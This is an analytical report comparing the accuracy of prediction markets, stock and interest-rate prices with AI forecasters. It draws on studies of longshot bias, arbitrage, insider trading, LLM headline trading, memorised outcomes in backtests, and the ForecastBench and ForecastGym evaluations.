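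The bias is less clear on Polymarket. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analysed 588 million trades and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent, with a margin of error from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. The loss shrinks to 6% if every contract counts equally, and becomes a 4% gain if related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election, are grouped and each group counts equally. Longshots did worse in events with many contracts and in events that attracted a lot of longshot money.

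The results also differ by subject:

| Subject on Polymarket | Return on longshots, each contract equal | Return on longshots, each dollar equal |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16% | −46% |
| Crypto | −15% | −13% |
| Finance | −3% | −72% |
| Weather | −25% | +25% |
| Sport | +2% | +18% |

The figures for sport are consistent with no bias. An AI forecaster that lowered every low price by the same proportion would probably have improved on Polymarket's prices for politics and crypto, but not for sport. There is also little money to be made from this correction, since purchases below 10 cents made up only 1.2% of spending.

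### Contracts that contradict one another

A trader can spot some pricing errors without any opinion about the event. Suppose a football market offers Yes at 45 cents for one team, 25 cents for the draw and 27 cents for the other team. Buying all three costs 97 cents and pays one dollar whatever the result. A trade like this, which guarantees a profit, is called arbitrage.

Prices in separate markets can also contradict each other. If "Team A wins" costs 50 cents and "Team A wins by at least two goals" costs 55, the second price must be too high relative to the first. A trader could buy Yes on the first for 50 cents and No on the second for 45. At least one of them pays a dollar, and both do if the team wins by a single goal.

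In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025 and estimated that traders had made about $40 million from them. This was at most about 1% of the amount traded, since Polymarket's trading around the 2024 elections alone exceeded $3.7 billion.

Comparing every pair of markets would have taken too long, so Saguillo and colleagues narrowed the search by date and topic and used a language model to work out which contracts depended on each other. An AI forecaster could use the same method to make its own forecasts consistent, or to adjust prices that can't all be right. Profiting from the contradictions is harder, because the trades don't happen simultaneously and the price of the second contract may have moved by the time the first purchase goes through.

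### One event, two prices

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, found persistent gaps between Polymarket's and Kalshi's prices on the 2024 presidential election, even after allowing for the cost of trading. The election should have been easy to price consistently, since traders exchanged $3.3 billion on Polymarket and over $1 billion on Kalshi, and everyone could follow the same news.

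They attribute much of this to differences in the settlement rules. For example, one exchange might pay when news organisations declare a winner, and another only when the winner takes office. If the declared winner died before the inauguration, only the first contract would pay, so it should cost slightly more, and the two prices can both be right. The exchanges also had partly different customers, and anyone who wanted to profit from a gap needed money on both.

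An AI forecaster therefore has to predict how the market will settle as well as what will happen, and some settlement rules are ambiguous or fit the facts badly. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome, which becomes final if nobody disputes it in time. If it is disputed, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the outcome. Saguillo and colleagues warn that a few large holders can influence the result. They also cite the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, where Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners, although the market could pay out on only one.

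Even a small risk of this kind matters for near-certain events. If an event has a 95% chance of happening and a 4% chance that the settlement contradicts the facts, the contract has only about a 91% chance of paying. A forecaster who ignored the rules would think it underpriced at 93 cents.

### The discount on distant events

A trader usually pays for a contract upfront and waits for it to settle. If the position earns no interest and money earns 4% a year elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar in five years is worth 82 cents today. Nobody would pay 90 cents for No on an impossible event five years away, because that money would grow to about $1.09 in a bank. Yes could therefore trade at 10 cents, and no trader would have a reason to correct the price.

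The same arithmetic leaves a wide range of possible prices for uncertain events. If an event five years away has a 10% chance, Yes is worth buying only below 8 cents (82% of 10 cents). No is worth buying only below 74 cents (82% of 90 cents), which corresponds to a Yes price above 26 cents. Between 8 and 26 cents, a trader who knows the true chance does better to leave the money in the bank. With one year to go, the range shrinks to between 9.6 and 13.5 cents.

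In a second paper, *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026), Gebele and Matthes give an example in which $1,000 spent on No earns about 4.2% after most of a year. That implies a No price of about 96 cents, so a Yes price of 4% may reflect a probability close to zero. They conclude that this discount accounts for a substantial share of the apparent miscalibration of distant contracts. This fits Le's finding that prices more than a month from settlement are too close to 50% in almost every subject.

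Interest can't explain the political prices a few days before settlement, though. A week's interest at 4% a year is less than a tenth of a cent per dollar, whereas Le estimates that the price of a 70-cent contract was off by 13 percentage points.

An exchange can shrink the range by paying interest on open positions, and can eliminate it by paying as much as traders could earn elsewhere. Anyone comparing an AI forecast with the price of a contract that settles far in the future therefore needs to check what interest the exchange currently pays.

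### Who wins and who loses

Jia and Sun (2027), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, examined 1.54 million Polymarket accounts in 2026 and found that 69% had lost money, while the most successful 1% took 89% of all the profits. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms* (2026) reported that more than half of the accounts that bet on the November 2026 US midterm elections lost money, and that the top 1% took 91% of the profits, or about $23 million. One person can own several accounts, so the figures for people may differ.

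A few large lucky bets would also concentrate profits this much, so a better test of skill is whether winners keep winning. Jia and Sun followed about 1,100 accounts with good records and found that those that made money in one week had 2.6 times the odds of making money in the next.

Most of that result disappears after removing accounts with exactly zero profit in the first week. Among the rest, knowing whether an account had just made money improved the Brier score for predicting its next week's result only from 0.248 to 0.246. But a few weeks of profits are a noisy measure of skill. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite other work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that did find a small group of persistently skilled traders. That work also found that prices tended to become more accurate after these traders' trades.

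Copying successful accounts did not reliably make money either. Jia and Sun made 20 real purchases of about a dollar each and lost $3.04, typically paying one cent more per contract than the account they copied. A larger simulation made $44 on 283 purchases but would have lost $12 without its best trade. Both tests are too small and short to rule out a modest profit, but the extra cent is a cost to anyone who buys after the account they are copying.

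Losses on longshots extend beyond a small group of habitual buyers. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the tenth of accounts most inclined to buy longshots made 27% of the next month's purchases of low-priced contracts, but earned about the same returns as other longshot buyers. Experienced accounts also lost on longshots, so experience alone may not eliminate this error.

### Trading against insiders

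Some bettors win because they know the outcome in advance. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, searched Polymarket for new accounts that placed a large bet on an unlikely outcome, collected the winnings and disappeared. Landymore (2026) reports in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* that 152 of these accounts bet on military events, won 97% of the time on average and made $8 million. That win rate is too high if the search favoured accounts that had won, but the authorities have made arrests in some cases of suspected insider trading by soldiers and officials.

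An insider's purchase usually makes the price more accurate. If an insider's buying pushes a contract on an air strike from 10 cents to 35 and the strike happens, the market's Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.42. Other traders can push the price further by copying the bet. Hours before the United States began bombing Iran, one suspected insider's bet attracted two copycat wagers of $200,000 and $100,000.

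Traders who sell to an insider lose money on the trade, even if their forecasts are correct given public information. Suppose a forecaster sells Yes contracts at 10 cents on strikes that have a 6% chance given all public information. If it sells 100 contracts in each of 100 such markets, it gains $940 in the 94 markets without a strike and loses $540 in the other six, for a profit of $400. Now suppose insiders know where the six strikes are coming, and their buying raises the forecaster's sales to 1,000 contracts in each of those markets. Its loss there rises to $5,400, so it loses $4,460 overall with the same probabilities.

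Economists call this adverse selection, and makers normally protect themselves with a wider spread. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) measured it in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Informed trading moved prices more in markets on a single name, such as one company, than in markets on broad subjects. Yet spreads in the single-name markets were only modestly wider, and makers earned twice as much per contract, because other traders bet too heavily on Yes in markets that mostly settled as No. Those traders' losses more than covered what makers lost to insiders.

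That protection works best for a maker who trades with everyone. An AI forecaster that reads only public information and trades wherever it disagrees most with the price is less protected, because some of its largest disagreements will come just after an insider has moved the price. When a price jumps suddenly with no public explanation, such a forecaster has reason to move its probability toward the market's, particularly on military action or company announcements, where a few people know the outcome early.

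## Stock and interest-rate prices against machine forecasts

A prediction-market contract eventually pays a dollar or nothing, so anyone can check how accurate its price was as a forecast. A share has no final payout like this and may pay dividends for decades, so the only quick check on today's price is tomorrow's price, which traders may also get wrong. Researchers therefore usually ask whether a trading rule earns more than it should, which requires them to estimate how much it should earn.

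### Skill or a reward for risk

Most investors dislike risk, so risky shares have to offer higher returns on average. The simplest standard model estimates how far a portfolio's return should exceed the safe interest rate. It multiplies the market's return above that rate by the portfolio's beta, which measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. Economists call any return beyond this estimate "alpha" and often treat it as a sign of skill.

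Suppose cash earns 4%, the market earns 10% and a portfolio chosen by a language model earns 13%. If the portfolio's beta is 1, its alpha is three percentage points. If its beta is 1.5, its expected return is also 13%, so its alpha is zero. If investors also earn an extra two points for the risk of holding small companies, a small-company portfolio with a beta of 1 and the same 13% return has an alpha of only one point. This illustrates Fama's difficulty with defining a normal return, because whether the 13% reflects skill or ordinary compensation for risk depends on the model of risk.

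The reward for risk may also change over time. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) found that ChatGPT's reading of the news helps predict the return on the overall US stock market, and linked this to models in which that reward varies. If a pandemic frightens investors, they may hold shares only at prices low enough to offer high expected returns. A language model that detects the fear in news reports could then predict those returns without finding any mistake in the price.

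Risk is a less plausible explanation for the returns of strategies that hold shares for about a day and bet on some companies against others. The holding period is short, as with contracts that settle within days, and the portfolio depends little on the direction of the market.

### Trading on headlines

The best-known test is of short-term forecasts. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave GPT-4 news headlines about 4,123 US companies and asked whether each was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have read about the outcomes.

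GPT-4's ratings matched the direction of the market's first reaction to overnight news on 93% of days. Nobody could have traded on this, because prices had already moved by the time the market opened. Prices then tended to drift slightly further in the same direction. The first reaction was 2.65 percentage points higher after a positive rating than after a negative one, and the gap grew by another 0.32 points over the next trading day. The opening price therefore reflected about nine-tenths of the combined response.

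To profit from the remaining tenth, Lopez-Lira and Tang simulated buying shares with good news and short-selling those with bad news (borrowing shares to sell in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). The trades earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs, although they matched the direction of the drift on only 58% of days. Adjusting for standard measures of risk hardly changed the average return.

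Small companies and bad news contributed most. The next day's returns after positive and negative ratings differed by about 0.98 percentage points among the smallest companies, compared with 0.17 among the rest. Prices responded fully and at once to earnings reports and clinical trial results, but they drifted after share dealings by company insiders, dividend announcements and presentations at healthcare conferences. Most professional investors are probably watching for earnings reports, whereas a conference presentation by a small healthcare company may get very little attention.

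GPT-4 also made systematic mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, it rated announcements of new shares or convertible notes as good news, on the grounds that the money would pay for growth. Its ratings did unusually badly on these announcements.

Whether the strategy makes money depends on trading costs. Its cumulative return over the whole period was about 700% without costs. The return fell to just over 300% if buying and later selling a share cost 0.05% of its value, and to just over 100% if it cost 0.10%. At 0.20% the strategy lost money, because it replaced positions worth about 1.9 times its capital every day. Costs therefore took 0.38% a day, more than the 0.34% it earned. Small companies' shares, where the errors were largest, are usually also the most expensive to trade. Replacing only a quarter of the portfolio each day reduced the total cost, but if each trade cost 0.10%,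 this improved return relative to risk only slightly.

The returns also declined. A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average return above the safe rate divided by the volatility of its returns, usually stated per year. Before costs, this strategy's ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest investors using language models were correcting the errors, in line with a general tendency for returns to shrink once a strategy is public. In i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira said the basic version had probably already stopped working but might do better in less efficient markets.

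So the GPT-4 results are best treated as history. Newer models read headlines better, but other traders can use them too. Positive findings continue to appear, including a report in *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) that AI agents' assessments of current conditions predict stock returns. But predictable returns can be too small to cover trading costs, as GPT-4's were when trading cost 0.20%.

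Language models seem to do worse when they forecast from past returns instead of news. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that the models expected recent trends to continue, although individual shares tend to reverse over short periods. Their forecasts were also too optimistic on average, and their ranges of likely outcomes were too narrow.

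### Remembered prices

Lopez-Lira and Tang tested GPT-4 only on news from after its training data ended. Many other researchers have run backtests, which simulate a strategy on past data, over years covered by the model's training data. A good result may then come from memorized outcomes. A model that had memorized whether a share rose or fell on one day in ten, and picked at random on the other nine, would be right 55% of the time with no ability to forecast. That is not far below GPT-4's 58%.

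*MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which a later model, GPT-4o, recalled closing levels of the S&P 500 share index from its training period, at times almost perfectly. Neither telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date nor hiding identifying details prevented this.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a way to measure how much such memories matter. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They measured recall as the combined probability the model gave to "up" and "down".

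On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Without being told about the loan, the model put the probability that the shares went up that day at about 99.99%. A backtest that shows the model the loan headline and counts "up" as a successful prediction may therefore be testing only the model's memory.

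Across the whole sample, a rating one step more positive, such as neutral instead of negative, predicted a 0.21% higher return the next day. The ratings predicted returns more strongly on dates the model seemed to remember. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall raised the effect by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. Recall also predicted returns without any headline. The same approach, applied to forecasts of companies' investment spending from earnings calls, found a smaller increase of about 12%.

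Average recall dropped almost to zero for dates after the model's training data ended in December 2023, which is strong evidence that the measure captures memory. Gao and colleagues also found that the link between recall and accuracy disappeared in 2024. This is weaker evidence, because when recall is near zero on every date, it hardly varies enough to estimate a link.

According to *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026), models' forecasts differ from market prices mainly because the models confidently misremember facts; missing knowledge matters much less. When an AI forecaster disagrees sharply with a price, one simple precaution is to check the facts it cites from memory.

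Researchers can avoid leakage from training by testing a model only on dates after its training data ends, but this leaves short samples. They can also train models only on text from before a given date. Gao and colleagues cite one such model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It is less than a tenth the size of the Llama model they tested, so testing it probably can't show how well a leading model would have forecast in 2015.

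### Two decades instead of six months

Tests of AI trading programs have often been very small. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists one that used three stocks for three months and two others that used five or six stocks for six months. The stocks were often well-known winners such as Tesla and Amazon. Backtesting a program on today's famous companies gives it an unfair advantage, because someone choosing stocks in 2004 could not have known which companies would become famous.

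Researchers reran a program called FinMem on its original test period, from October 2022 to April 2023. Its developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla. The reruns gained 20% with one language model and 5% with another, while Tesla's shares fell by 20%. On Microsoft, the developers had reported a 23% gain, but one rerun lost 7% and the other gained 13%, while holding the shares would have gained 21%. Results that change this much with the choice of language model are poor evidence of skill.

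Li and colleagues then built a larger test, FINSABER, covering 2004 to 2024. For each period, it drew stocks from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later failed or left the stock market. The programs decided each day whether to buy, hold or sell each stock. The table compares FinMem and a similar program, FinAgent, with buying and holding the same stocks, and with ARIMA, a decades-old statistical method that forecasts prices from past prices.

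| Strategy | Random stocks: return per year | Random stocks: Sharpe ratio | Recent risers: return per year | Recent risers: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |

FinAgent had the highest return on stocks that had recently risen, but it took far more risk than ARIMA. Its alpha on those stocks was 6.6 percentage points a year, but luck alone would produce an alpha at least that far from zero about one time in three. Neither program had a statistically significant alpha in any group for which Li and colleagues report one.

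The programs did poorly partly because they held too little stock when prices rose. In years when the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. FinMem also traded too much and spent five to nine times as much of its money on commissions as FinAgent did.

The language models' training data probably covered much of this period. Li and colleagues argue that this could only have helped the models, which makes the models' poor results more convincing. Their argument is mostly right, though incorrect recall of events could have made the forecasts worse.

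FINSABER doesn't contradict the headline results. FinMem and FinAgent had to decide when to own a stock, and time spent out of a rising market is expensive. Lopez-Lira and Tang compared companies with one another on the day of the news, a narrower task that suits a language model better. The FINSABER tests also used only public data and two models that are now old, GPT-4o and a smaller version of it.

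### How long a record has to be

Live trading avoids the problem of remembered prices, but it produces evidence slowly. After T years, a strategy's average excess return is about S√T standard errors above zero, where S is its annual Sharpe ratio. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 therefore needs four years to reach two standard errors.

| True Sharpe ratio | Months needed to reach two standard errors |
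|---|---|
| 0.5 | 192 |
| 1.0 | 48 |
| 1.22 (headline strategy, early 2024) | 32 |
| 2.0 | 12 |
| 2.97 (headline strategy, whole period) | 5 |

Even after that long, the strategy has only about a 50% chance of showing a result that strong, because its luck may be worse than average. Li and colleagues give three years as the usual minimum for testing daily trading, which is long enough for a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of about 1.15.

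The headline strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 2.33 in 2023 to 1.22 in early 2024. That drop could easily be chance, because a Sharpe ratio measured over five months has a standard error of about 1.5. The decline since 2021 is roughly two standard errors, so it is more believable but still not certain.

Contests that give language models money to trade for a few weeks or months are therefore nearly useless for identifying the best one. If ten models with no skill traded independently for three months, the winner's Sharpe ratio would average about 3, as good as the headline strategy's over its whole history.

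Contests that score many separate forecasts can provide more evidence in the same time. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published by Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, reports that a bot built by the startup Preseen beat every human in Market Pulse, a finance tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. One win could still be luck, and Preseen's results in general Metaculus tournaments varied: a Preseen bot came third in one that spring and was around 40th partway through the next.

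The article also reports that FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, says it is beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which balances bets for and against different companies so that overall market movements roughly cancel out. The company's claim comes without a start date, volatility or costs. It is also unclear what the 25% is measured against, since a market-neutral portfolio would normally be compared with cash.

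If FutureSearch earned 25 percentage points a year more than cash with a volatility of 15%, its Sharpe ratio would be 1.67, and 17 months of trading would be reasonable evidence of skill. With a volatility of 30%, the same evidence would take almost six years. The teams with the best results are also the most likely to talk about them. If 100 teams without any skill each traded for a year, two or three would have a Sharpe ratio above 2 by chance.

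*Astral Codex Ten* finds the claim believable, partly because the company says it has beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. The article also mentions that the trading firm Jane Street is building its own data centre. That suggests the firm expects to profit from computing power, but it doesn't show that AI forecasts have made money.

### Forecasting the Federal Reserve

Forecasts of interest-rate decisions are much easier to score than forecasts of share prices, because the Federal Reserve announces a decision about eight times a year. Interest-rate futures give an implied probability for each decision. If the Fed's main rate is 4.00% and futures for the month after a meeting imply a rate of 3.80%, traders expect an average cut of 0.20 percentage points. If the only possibilities are no change and a cut of 0.25 points, the implied probability of a cut is 0.20 divided by 0.25, or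 80%. This figure can be too high if investors use the futures as insurance against a cut.

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared an AI forecasting system with the market and with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The test covered Fed decisions from November 2024 onward and included controls against leakage. *Not So Fast* describes the results, but its publisher, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in how accurate they appear.

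The AI system was about as accurate as the market, but much of that accuracy seems to have come from the market itself. It wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for its April 2026 meeting forecast. A week before the September 2025 meeting, it wrote that it had started from Polymarket and FedWatch, a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities. A system that looks up the market's probability and changes it slightly will score about as well as the market even if it adds no information. Hiding market prices from the system, as Lee and colleagues did, would give a better idea of what it contributes.

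Superforecasters appear to have done better than the market. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites another *Financial Times* analysis, which found them 30% more accurate on average than futures prices at forecasting Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* reports that they also did better in 2023. If that advantage is real, futures prices contained errors that public information could have corrected, and the AI system missed them.

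The evidence is thin, however, because the AI test covers only about 14 meetings, most of which were probably easy to predict. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was below 90% for a time. The Fed cut rates, so a forecast of 100% beat a market price of 92% by only 0.006 on the Brier score. If the Fed had left rates alone, the same forecast would have scored 0.15 worse than the market. The extra confidence was therefore justified only if the true chance of a cut was above 96%, and one meeting isn't enough evidence of that.

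The superforecasters did better in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures prices moved sharply toward an end to the Fed's rate increases. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because the Fed had given no sign of stopping, and they were right. An AI system that starts from futures prices would probably have followed the market.

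## AI forecasts scored against the market price

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. They may still be less accurate than the market price, because a busy market may be more accurate than the best humans. If the AI and human forecasters can both see the price, equal scores may only mean that both stayed close to it. It therefore helps to know whether a test compared the AI forecaster with a price, the combined forecast of a crowd or a group of selected experts, and whether the AI could look up the price first.

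### How ForecastBench keeps score

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI forecasts with superforecasters' forecasts. Each round has 500 questions, half "dataset questions" and half "market questions". A computer program writes the dataset questions from templates and public data series, such as conflict records, economic statistics and share prices. The market questions come from four forecasting websites; one is whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record.

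Of these websites, only Polymarket is a real-money prediction market. Manifold's traders use play money, while Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative ask people for probabilities and combine the answers. A "market price" on ForecastBench can therefore be a crowd's forecast rather than a price at which anyone could trade. Forecasters normally see this figure with the question, but it is ten days old by the time their forecasts are due.

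The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. On market questions, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts that of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If that price was 80% and the event happened, the market's squared error is 0.04. A forecaster who gave 90% has a squared error of 0.01, for an adjusted score of −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the market, and copying the due-date price always gives zero. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty statistically.

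The leaderboard then converts the result to the Brier Index, on which 100% is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results. For market questions, the formula is 100 × (1 − √(s + C)), where s is the adjusted score and C is the market's average squared error over all the questions that have settled. When C rises, everyone's index falls, which is why the superforecasters' index on market questions dropped from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024.

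### Parity with superforecasters

Several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on this test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones but otherwise does its research and combines forecasts much as the AIA Forecaster does. Cassi AI's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

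The AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', but this doesn't show that the two are equally accurate. For Cassi, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so two equally good forecasters would often differ by at least this much by chance. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The superforecasters' score on market questions is based on only 57 settled questions, and a sample that small can give results like these even when one side is moderately better. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that the comparison becomes less reliable as the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts age.

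Good Judgment objected that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas it normally relies on discussion and updating. It also objected that forecasters can answer some of the market questions from sports databases or climate records, so those questions test little judgment about new situations.

An earlier article, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, gives a reason to wait before trusting a new ranking. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, after more questions had settled, three of them had fallen behind. By July, the institute counted 17 entries ahead of the superforecasters on that leaderboard, which is harder to attribute to noise.

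Good Judgment's objections are reasonable if the question is whether AI has caught up with the best human teams. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 that might help answer that, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. The objections matter much less when comparing AI with the market price, because the market's accuracy doesn't depend on how the superforecasters were organised two years ago.

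### What copying the price would score

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses ForecastBench's data to compare the accuracy of AI forecasts with that of the market price. Dominus is a pseudonym, but anyone can check the results using the public code and data. The paper covers the 527 entries that had at least 50 settled market questions as of August 11, 2026. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate.

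This comparison puts the forecasters at a slight disadvantage, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due rather than the older price they saw. On the 3,175 questions for which both prices are known, the newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084. Some entries may therefore have beaten the older price but lost to the newer one. On the public leaderboard, 88% of 273 entries scored no better than the newer price, and 75% scored no better than the older one.

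The two entries that came closest to beating the price were Cassi's and the superforecasters' median forecast. On their 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 against 0.100 for the market, a skill score of +0.17. Each of the two entries was significantly better than the price when tested on its own. But about 90 of the 527 entries were not clearly worse than the price, and if none of those had a real advantage, about two would still look significantly better by chance.

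Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve a separate test because others had singled them out beforehand. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench has used as its human reference group since 2024, but less so for Cassi, which the institute singled out for scoring well on largely the same data.

The table shows forecasters' scores on market questions. The last column converts the index back to a Brier score (lower is better) on questions of average difficulty.

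| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 |
| The institute's own test models, price hidden | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, price shown | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Including the price raised their index in 29 of 30 runs, typically by about 16 points. Without the price, the models did little better than a constant forecast of 50%. When they were given the price, their changes to it made it less accurate on average. These are plain models without the search tools that the best entries use, so Cassi probably gains less than 16 points from the price.

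Some entries seem to repeat the market price. Good Judgment's article quotes the institute's finding that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. For one anonymous entry among the top 30, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. These matches don't prove copying, because about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster would be close to the price on those. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one wrote that the current figure of 36% seemed about right.

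A good score on ForecastBench's market questions therefore shows that a forecaster can improve a little on a price it can see, but not how well it would forecast without one.

### Leakage through search

To test an AI forecaster without the market price, researchers have to hide the price from it. If they use past events, they also have to hide the outcome, which is harder because a language model may have learned it in training, as with Kodak's share price in 2020, or may find it in a web search.

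The usual precaution is to ask the search service only for pages published before the forecast date. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested how well that works in *ForecastGym*. They had saved search results for Polymarket and Kalshi questions while these were still open. After settlement, they repeated two of the searches for each of 60 questions with the date filter on, and asked Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to forecast from the new results.

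| Search service | Questions whose outcome the results all but gave away | Gemini's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Exa, date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Tavily, date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper, date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, searched while questions were open | 10% | 0.224 |

Gemini forecast very well with Exa's filtered results, mostly because those results contained the answers. The 10% in the last row consists mainly of false alarms and cases where the answer was already public at the time of the forecast, so it is not real leakage.

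The filters fail because publication dates are unreliable. A sports website may post a preview of a match and later replace the text with the final score without changing the date. Most pages have no date, and Exa's filter let these through. Even a perfect date filter would not be enough, because search engines choose and rank old pages using current information. After a surprise result, the one article that predicted it may have moved to the top of the results.

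Training dates also need care. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without search results. They assumed the models couldn't have memorised the outcomes of questions that settled after June 2025. But they list January 2026 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data, so that data could include some of those outcomes. This doesn't seem to have helped the model much. Its Brier score of 0.189 was no better than the 0.183 of Claude Opus 4.1, whose training data ended in March 2025. Both beat the 0.216 from always forecasting the overall share of questions that settled as Yes, but this test didn't compare them with the market price.

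### ForecastGym's test with the price hidden

Tao and colleagues kept search results from revealing the outcomes by using only results saved before the outcomes were known. On September 14, 2026, they began following 150 questions that would close within two weeks and had prices between 10% and 90%. Every two days, a language model wrote search queries for each question, and four commercial search services returned results. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers gave several AI models the saved results in the order they were collected and asked for a probability at each step. They removed any result that showed the market price so the models couldn't copy it.

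The table shows the last forecast before each event for the 144 questions with a clear outcome. The models read results from Tavily, which Tao and colleagues chose as the main search service before seeing any forecasts.

| Forecaster | Brier score without search results | Brier score with search results | Skill score against the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | – | 0.176 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.266 | 0.208 | −0.18 |
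| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 | −0.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 | −0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 | −0.39 |

Across all the forecasts, the market price beat every model by a statistically significant margin. Without search results, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol after the questions had settled, but its poor score without search results suggests that it didn't recall the outcomes from its training data.

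All these scores are much worse than those on ForecastBench, including the market's, because Tao and colleagues left out questions with near-certain answers.

The market's Brier score also improved as the events approached, from 0.215 when the collection began to 0.176 at the end, while the models' scores stayed roughly flat. Traders seem to have picked up late information that the models didn't find or didn't use.

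On ordinary sports contracts (who wins, by how much, and the total score), the models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score. These contracts made up more than half of the forecasts, so the gap on everything else was about twice the average, and it was concentrated in subjects such as album sales, review scores and awards. The models may do well in sport because the useful public information, such as injuries and recent form, is easy to find in news articles. It may also be impossible to predict these matches much better than the basic facts allow, which would limit the market's advantage.

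### Missing information and misreading

The average of the four main models was as well calibrated as the market, and its probabilities were spread just as widely. But it had only about half the market's discrimination, meaning that it more often gave high probabilities to events that didn't happen and low ones to events that did.

Tao and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in the 111 cases where the models trailed the market by more than 0.1. The whole gap came from these cases, which were 19% of the total, and the models did slightly better than the market on the rest. The researchers gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the outcomes this time and had it look in each case for a fact that would have improved the forecast, then check whether the models had seen it. Gemini attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had missed as to information they had misread.

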